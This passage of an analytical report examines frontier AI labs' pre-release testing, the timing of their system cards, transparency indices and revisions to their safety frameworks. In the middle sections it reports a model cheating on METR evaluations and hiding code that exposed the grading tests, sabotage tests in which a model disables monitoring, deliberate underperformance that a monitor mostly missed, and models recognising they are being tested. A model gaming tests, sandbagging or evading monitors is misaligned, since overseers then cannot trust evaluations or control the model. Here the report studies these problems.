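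A short testing window can also limit what evaluators investigate. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

### More tests and more releases

The range of tests grew even as testing periods shrank. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran 18 capability evaluations of its own: seven in biology, six in cybersecurity and five on whether the model could speed up AI research. Outside organisations ran others. The automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 hours on high-end chips, which would have taken a single chip about 80 years. OpenAI's defence that automation saves time is therefore reasonable for this kind of work.

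Some newer tests are designed to reveal bad behaviour by the model itself. In one, OpenAI had Astra do an ordinary coding task inside a copy of the company's systems while following a secret instruction to commit sabotage, such as disabling the monitoring or moving protected model weights. OpenAI then checked whether its monitors detected the sabotage. In another, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, the new model writes the last reply in real past conversations, and the company counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks this way for Astra.

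Trials with people are harder to speed up. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help, and in biology that can take weeks of laboratory work. For both GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI cited previous laboratory trials and said further ones might change its assessment. So a company can run hundreds of automated tests on each new model and still rely on older evidence from uplift trials, which are the slowest tests and perhaps the most informative. The Financial Times' sources had complained of a similar problem with fine-tuning.

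Releases have also become more frequent, which complicates any claim that companies test less. Suppose a developer releases one model in a year and tests it for 180 days, then some years later releases nine models in a year and tests each for 25 days. Its total testing has risen to 225 days, even though each model is tested for less time.

1 × 180 = 180 days of testing a year

9 × 25 = 225 days of testing a year

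Time per model has fallen by 86 percent, but total testing time has risen by 25 percent. Nine models is a realistic number, since OpenAI released at least that many between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026. But the total rises only if each model is tested for more than 20 days, and most of the outside testers in the table had less time than that. Companies' own testing may well last longer, but they don't publish how long it takes.

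A higher total is more reassuring when the models are similar. If all nine are small updates, what testers learn about one largely carries over to the next, and OpenAI makes a similar point about using the same red-teamers for many launches. But if one of the nine is much more capable than its predecessors, it still gets only 25 days, and testing the other eight doesn't make its users any safer.

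### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

By 2026, some test results had stopped being informative, a serious problem that longer testing would do little to fix. Most of OpenAI's original hacking challenges had become too easy, so the company assembled 63 harder ones that GPT-5.3 Codex had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7 percent on them. OpenAI also replaced tests of AI research ability. With Astra, it began retiring two of its three tests for designing new biological agents and added three new ones, while reporting Astra's results on the two old tests one last time. A careful company would phase out tests this way, which counts against the suspicion that companies retire tests merely to save effort. However, replacing tests makes it hard to compare models over several years.

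METR (2026) could not get a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol that it considered robust, because the model cheated on its tests. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup, and in one case it hid code in its submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded the attempts that involved cheating.

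Whether cheating counted as failure or success had made little difference seven months earlier, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes if cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. METR had the final version of Sol, so the old complaint about checkpoints did not apply.

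Longer tasks would help, since most tasks in METR's original measure took people eight hours or less. METR acknowledged in its February 2026 progress report that it had to build much longer ones. But models need more time to attempt longer tasks, so a testing window of a few days is more limiting than it was in 2023. Some behaviour may also appear only in extended use. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during internal use, and that the company's existing evaluations had missed this. It concluded that no fixed set of tests could cover everything a model might do.

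A model may also behave well because it has recognized that it is being tested. In Apollo's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model mentioned in 16 percent of samples that someone might be evaluating its alignment, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate could mean that Sol noticed less often, or that it noticed and didn't write it down. Deployment simulation is less prone to this problem because it uses real conversations. OpenAI found that Sol almost never reasoned about being graded or monitored when tested this way.

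Deliberate underperformance is the hardest case because it would defeat the capability tests that safety frameworks depend on. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, and the experiment doesn't indicate that it would underperform on its own initiative. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. Running the same tests for longer would not change that. METR argues that checking whether models are learning to evade detection requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers don't get in a conventional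 evaluation before release.

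## System cards that came late or not at all, and fuller ones since

Outsiders without that kind of access depend on the system card, and they need it by the time the model comes out. A company that has to finish the card before launch must write down what the tests found and why the risks are acceptable while it can still delay the release. A card published weeks later can only explain a decision the company has already made. Critics who notice a missing test can ask for it next time, but the public is already using the current model and other businesses are building products on it.

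A late card doesn't prove that the testing was late, because the company may have run every test and not yet written up the results. Outsiders can't tell whether it did until the card appears. A card published on launch day is still too late for them to object before the release, though customers can learn from it what they are adopting.

The table sets the disputed releases of 2025 beside several major releases of 2026.

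| Product | Released | Card published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 Feb 2025 | 25 Feb 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 Apr 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 Jul 2025 | 20 Aug 2025 | Up to 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated (Google) | 12 Feb 2026 | 19 Feb 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 days |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | 5 Mar 2026 | 5 Mar 2026 | None |
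| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 Mar 2026 | None of its own | – |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 9 Jul 2026 | None at launch | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 Sep 2026 | 1 Sep 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2026 | None |

### The companies' defences in 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model without a system card and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". When Nolan and Kahn asked about the missing card for *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025), Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn noted that OpenAI had also been weeks late with its card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

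Google's lateness followed from its own policy. The company publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). In the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed report for the whole model family once the 2.5 series became generally available. It published that report in late June, three months after the public first got the model.

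The White House commitments of 2023 made no exception for experimental models, and Google's own benchmark claims suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro was powerful enough to need a report. But the commitments set no deadline, so Google was technically right when, as Fortune reported, it called the accusation that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". Still, the promise doesn't constrain a company much if the company chooses a model's label and the label determines when the report is due. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* web page notes that Gemini 2.0 Pro only ever had an experimental release, so under Google's policy a full report on it would never have been due.

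Google had also promised in Seoul to explain whether outsiders, including governments, helped assess its models' risks. In April it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied, five months after the release, that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had tested the model. The lawmakers wanted Google to publish its reports on a fixed timetable and to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, which would have closed the experimental loophole.

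OpenAI said it published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models did outperform it on many benchmarks. The White House commitments applied only to models beyond the state of the art, so whether OpenAI owed a report depends on what that standard means. Nolan and Kahn read it as rising with the industry, in which case OpenAI owed none. If it means the best models of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was almost certainly covered, since it was an improved successor to GPT-4.

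A system card for GPT-4.1 would have helped businesses choose between models when OpenAI first sold it to software developers in April. VentureBeat reported some of its safety scores a month later, when OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on resisting jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini.

xAI had the weakest case. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, pointed out within days of Grok 4's release that it had no card. The company did not reply when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations but gave no results. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but in Seoul it had promised transparency about its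 risk assessments. It couldn't plausibly use OpenAI's excuse, because xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) boasts that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities". (The card gives 20 August as the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have shortened the gap.) While the public waited, users discovered that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

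Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep such basic promises were releasing models too quickly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the pressure to be first had grown. Both were outsiders inferring the cause. Still, a card takes little effort compared with training a frontier model, so a company that launches without one has probably put its release date first. Rasmussen would expect that kind of choice under competition.

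### Releases in 2026

Among the main releases of 2026 in the table, late or missing cards were more common for special versions and for xAI's models than for flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to ordinary subscribers over the following days, so most users could read the card before they could use the model. OpenAI also published documents for lesser models, including a card for GPT-5.5 Instant and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. It had declined to publish a card for GPT-4.1.

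xAI's record was erratic. The company dated xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) 17 November 2025 and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) 7 April 2026, which suggested that it had adopted the practice. Then it launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 with no card and no safety benchmarks of any kind, according to the news site Forkast. Forkast later complained that the next model had no card either, though SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, did publish one for Grok 4.6.

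The other 2026 disputes were about which product a card covers. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends more computing power on hard problems. It scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that its evaluations of that model therefore applied. Google later said it had run further safety tests, but it did not publish them. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been using the new model, which would mean the public had access to a frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing and the score make this plausible, but the extra computing power would explain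 some of the higher score.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro is a clearer example of the same problem. The blog post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means state of the art) notes that OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for the more expensive Pro version released the same day. One of the post's writers had noticed a similar gap by accident, after spending $6,000 of a colleague's computing budget running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper model. The scores were noticeably higher, and OpenAI had published no safety results to compare them with.

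The writers later corrected themselves. GPT-5.4 Pro is probably the same model as GPT-5.4, run several times in parallel with the best answer selected, which is how OpenAI had described the Pro version of GPT-5. A system that gives better answers may also give better answers about pathogens, which weakens the argument that Pro should be safe if the underlying model is. OpenAI had accepted this possibility in 2025, when it ran biology tests on GPT-5's Pro version because the model was close to the High threshold. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

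The gap in disclosure is wider for agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 prominent agents using information available up to the end of that year. Only four of them (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system cards, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no third-party testing for 23. Leon Staufer, who led the study, argues that an agent's safety depends on its planning, tools and memory as well as its underlying model.

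OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made all four of the agents with system cards, so the index is poor evidence that these companies have become less open. Most of the agents outside China ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and the index shows how much the three companies' disclosures leave out as other businesses turn their models into products.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to measure openness over time seems to show a steep fall. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company discloses about its main model.

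| Edition | Companies | Average | Top score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six |

In the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, OpenAI scored 48, Google 40 and Anthropic 36, according to Fortune (2023). *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators but changed the method by letting companies disclose new information in their submissions. Companies did so for 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the improvement in scores.

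*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also changed the criteria, adding 55 new indicators, altering 36 and keeping only 9 unchanged. Several became harder to satisfy. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed as much as before could easily have lost points.

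A composition effect also lowered the average. The index scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), for a total of 86 points. Using the unrounded average of 40.69, the other nine companies averaged

(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49.

The newcomers account for about half of the 17-point fall. The comparison is rough because five of the companies scored in 2024 had dropped out.

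Among companies in both editions, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Anthropic prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that do so tend to score considerably higher, so its small drop means little. OpenAI submitted a report both times, so its decline is harder to dismiss. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) connects this drop to Meta's failure to publish a technical report for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

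The index is an indirect measure of safety disclosure. It covers training data, energy use, customers and much else, and only ten of the 2025 indicators fall under risks and model mitigations. One of those ten is whether the company published its risk evaluations at the time of release. Wan and colleagues found that companies generally disclosed some risk evaluations, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. The 2025 scores are therefore good evidence that companies were not very open, but much weaker evidence of how much less open they had become.

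### Longer documents and candour

Safety documents have become much longer since Google's six pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is 200 pages long, and the section on dangerous capabilities in the original version of OpenAI's Astra card begins on page 71.

In 2025 Anthropic began publishing sabotage risk reports in addition to system cards. They explain why the company thinks a model is unlikely to cause a disaster by acting against its developer's wishes, and where that reasoning could be wrong. Since 2026 it has also published periodic Risk Reports, in which it considers threats and safeguards together to judge the overall risk from its models. A risk report has to argue for a conclusion, which gives critics specific claims to challenge, whereas a system card can present dozens of test results without explaining how they add up. But a report on a regular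 schedule can't replace a card at launch, since a company may release a new model between reports.

A system card's length is a poor measure of its candour, partly because some of the content is defensive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads these cards closely, says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of the material has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks as one would expect, so he tries to skip it. Most readers have less patience and may miss the important parts.

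OpenAI's February 2026 report on GPT-5.3-Codex says in its introduction that the company is "activating associated safeguards" for a model with High cybersecurity capability. Gallagher points out that OpenAI acknowledges only on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. A six-page card might have left this out, so the extra length helped the outsiders who found it. But a candid company would have put it in the introduction. OpenAI was more candid with Astra, listing the model's reduced monitorability among the seven points at the front of the card.

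Dated change logs are a more useful development, because they show readers what a company has corrected. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September. It corrected scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly and removed a chart it thought confusing. The most important change came on 9 September, six days after release, when OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also explained how one of them related to the model's training and to a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It added a fuller warning, missing when it first published the reassuring results, that finding no failures in these tests did not establish that the model would behave reliably elsewhere.

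## How the written safety frameworks were revised

Developers publish their safety frameworks in dated versions, so anyone can compare an old commitment with its replacement. Five of the eight revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came between February and July 2026. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy web page on 2 December. OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework and is writing another. Google DeepMind and Meta have also revised their frameworks.

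Changes to the promises in a framework don't always match changes in practice. Anthropic, for example, narrowed one of its security promises eight days before it began using much stronger security.

### Anthropic's early revisions

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models at the time needed ASL-2, more dangerous ones would need ASL-3, and Anthropic would define ASL-4 later. If a model became too capable for the safeguards available, the company would pause.

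The first version also called for a new round of dangerous-capability evaluations every three months. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished the latest round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests.

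That is a respectable reason, but Anthropic doubled the interval when it could have responded to a three-day delay by adding a grace period or lengthening the interval slightly.

The review listed three other shortfalls:

- Anthropic had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others it thought better. It rewrote the policy to allow this.
- In one domain, the tests could not show that a model was at least a factor of six short of the danger level, as the policy required. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer, because nobody could yet measure one with confidence.
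- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic began tracking these gaps.

Anthropic changed the rule to fit its practice in the first three of the four cases and set out to improve the practice only in the last. Alaska Airlines' greasing intervals grew longer through similar, reasonable-looking approvals, though Anthropic, unlike the airline, told the public about each lapse.

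Version 2.0 tightened the policy elsewhere by adding a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development. It also downgraded the threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. Reaching that threshold would previously have triggered stronger safeguards automatically, but now it would prompt only further testing and faster preparation. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

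Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and changed a footnote about the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic had excluded from the threats the standard covers were highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

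In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, Anthropic based its explanation on the dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. It argued that a universal jailbreak might let large numbers of people get help with a weapon, whereas very few employees could steal the model. This may well be correct, but Anthropic cited no new finding. It could have made the same argument at any time since 2023, and it did so in the month when it had to meet the standard.

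### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer contains the promise to hold a model back until the risk is acceptable. For each capability threshold, the new version lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and those it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone.

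Anthropic's own column includes its existing ASL-3 protections, which it promised to maintain or improve. The industry column lists a stronger security standard, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, which means protection against theft by a well-equipped state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had required at least that level of protection for any model able to accelerate AI progress dramatically.

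Anthropic changed several other commitments at the same time. It had promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It removed both that threshold and the promise. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with cyberattacks, which it had only been keeping under assessment, and added sabotage by AI systems.

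Anthropic added two new kinds of document, including a Risk Report that it must publish every three to six months, covering its riskiest internal models as well as its public ones. If the company thinks the absolute risk is high but goes ahead partly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, it has to explain the comparison. When that comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report.

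In the second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets itself public goals that it says are not hard commitments. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons safeguards, and judged the results against those of everyone in its bug bounty programme.

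### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that a pause by one developer might leave the world less safe, because the danger to society depends on all the developers together. If one paused to build better safeguards while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused would lose its place at the frontier, and with it much of its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

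Whether Anthropic's argument is right depends largely on how others would respond to a pause. The argument is strong if rivals would simply take the customers, but much weaker if a leading company's decision to stop would alarm governments into acting. Anthropic also has to be right that its own presence at the frontier makes AI safer, which is a convenient belief for any company to hold. It conceded in the policy that the situation it described had "not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a problem it expected.

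In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, give a mixed assessment. They report a second argument for the change, which is that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason to decide that a model hadn't crossed a danger threshold. Declaring that it had could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Their first reaction was rather negative, because dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking such a promise would have exposed a company to public scrutiny, and keeping it would have sent a believable warning because pausing requires a sacrifice. A Risk Report in which the company says the danger is too high and then defends the release would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without adopting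 the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

They became more positive on closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought an honest statement of what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and no other developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. Still, they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also thought that a company that blames a collective-action problem should lobby harder for regulation.

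It is better to admit that a promise is weak than to overstate it, but this is a stronger defense of Anthropic's announcement than of the policy itself. Anthropic already had a way to lower its safeguards if rivals behaved recklessly.

### How the competitor clause widened

The first version of that clause was very narrow. Williams and Freund point out in a footnote that Anthropic said in 2023 it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in ordinary commercial competition, if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also press the US government to act. The change log does not mention this revision.

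Before version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and would lower them if rivals did not have them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One is passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Follows its own plan |
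| The evidence is unclear | Full safeguards, or a pause | Follows its own plan |
| All those at the same level can make a strong case for safety | Full safeguards, or a pause | Matches them, delaying if necessary |
| None is close to catching up | Full safeguards, or a pause | Makes a strong case for safety itself, delaying if necessary |

The second row matters most, because companies rarely know much about each other's security or unreleased models. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which row applies. Its full safeguards used to apply even when it was uncertain about rivals, but now that uncertainty means the stronger commitments do not apply. The last two rows cover only "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Because OpenAI and Anthropic release major models within days of each other, Anthropic would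 find it hard to show that no competitor was close.

Version 3.0 did add one commitment that could strengthen Anthropic's safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match it, though it doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It did so on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders had no written rule setting out when Anthropic would pause or what would have to happen before it resumed.

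### OpenAI's second framework and its planned third

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it rated high or lower.

Version 2, of 15 April 2025, rates a model's ability separately from its safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old rating already took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model with excellent safeguards could have passed under either version.

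The new competitor clause was a clearer loosening. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than its rival. Fortune's summary, that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival already had, leaves out most of these conditions. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether nearly all of them are met, and it could be more protective than a reckless competitor while still having weak safeguards.

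OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying it did not meet the new criteria for severe harm. It said it would instead handle the problem through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for violations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI had defined the critical level as content able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and a model that could produce such content would be alarming regardless of the terms of service.

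Legal requirements later led OpenAI to restore part of the category. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. The document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the company now assesses harmful manipulation under the new document but not under the Preparedness Framework.

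In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) classified the wording of version 2 by whether it requires, encourages or merely allows an action, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks. They concluded that the framework calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of those risks, and that it lets the chief executive release systems with very dangerous capabilities. The finding about coverage is a little unfair, since OpenAI wrote the framework for catastrophes and the catalogue includes many lesser harms. The finding about the chief executive's discretion is more serious, but it is not evidence of a decline, because Coggins and colleagues examined only one version and company leaders also had the final say in 2023.

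In both versions, OpenAI promised to stop development at the Critical level. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't worked out what safeguards would allow it to start again. This became a practical question in August 2026, when the company found that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause at that point, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

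On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company's reason was that its rules mostly date from 2023 and poorly fit the systems it now builds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. The new version's treatment of the Critical level will matter most, because that is the only pause commitment at a leading developer that has demonstrably required the company to give something up.

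### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind added risks to its framework while making its promises less definite. In the first version, from May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols to keep the model short of the danger level. In the February 2025 version, it said its response "may involve" such a pause. It also added the risk of models deceiving their developers, and said that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic made similar industry-wide recommendations a year later, and they attracted far more attention. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion.

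Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and said Meta would stop developing a model whose risk was critical. Its 2026 successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, also covered loss of control but used weaker language about stopping development.

### Coding the changes

The table codes each material change by its effect on what the company has promised and lists the nearest trigger. "Knowledge" means a new finding or a better understanding of a danger, "cost" means the old rule had become difficult to meet or soon would, and "competitor" means the change was about what rivals do.

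| Developer and date | Change | Coding | Nearest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Evaluations every six months, not three | Weaker | Cost |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Self-replication no longer triggers safeguards automatically | Weaker | Knowledge |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Stronger | Knowledge |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Wider competitor clause | Weaker | Competitor |
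| Anthropic, Mar 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stronger | Knowledge |
| Anthropic, Mar 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Weaker | Cost |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Weaker | Cost |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | No pause commitment | Weaker | Competitor |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | State-proof security only an industry recommendation | Weaker | Cost |
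| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Risk Reports and Roadmap | Stronger | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Apr 2026 | AI research threshold clarified | Neutral | Knowledge |
| Anthropic, Apr 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve reviewers | Stronger | Unclear |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | Neutral | Knowledge |
| Anthropic, Jul 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed | Weaker | Knowledge |
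| Anthropic, Jul 2026 | Fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports | Weaker | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | New competitor clause | Weaker | Competitor |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Persuasion no longer tracked | Weaker | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Ability and safeguards rated separately | Neutral | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Feb 2025 | A hold on development becomes optional | Weaker | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Feb 2025 | Adoption may depend on other developers | Weaker | Competitor |
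| Google DeepMind, Sep 2025 | Harmful manipulation added | Stronger | Knowledge |
| Meta, 2026 | Loss of control added | Stronger | Unclear |
| Meta, 2026 | Weaker language about stopping | Weaker | Unclear |

Fourteen of the 23 changes made a promise weaker, six made one stronger and three were neutral. These totals wrongly give every change the same weight, since the pause commitment was the central promise of Anthropic's first policy and the rule about who sees an unredacted report was a detail. Another reader would also divide the changes differently, and could get a smaller share of weakened promises by listing each new element of the Risk Reports separately.

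Developers strengthened their frameworks mostly by adding risks to look for and information to publish, but the parts they weakened were mostly requirements to act, or to stop an activity, if they found a risk.

### What the timing indicates

Barkett and colleagues proposed testing whether revisions followed new safety information or competitive events. Of the fourteen promises that became weaker, four are closest to a cost, four to competitors and two to new knowledge, while four are unclear. None of the six that became stronger is closest to a cost or a competitor. On its face, this favours drift over learning as an explanation.

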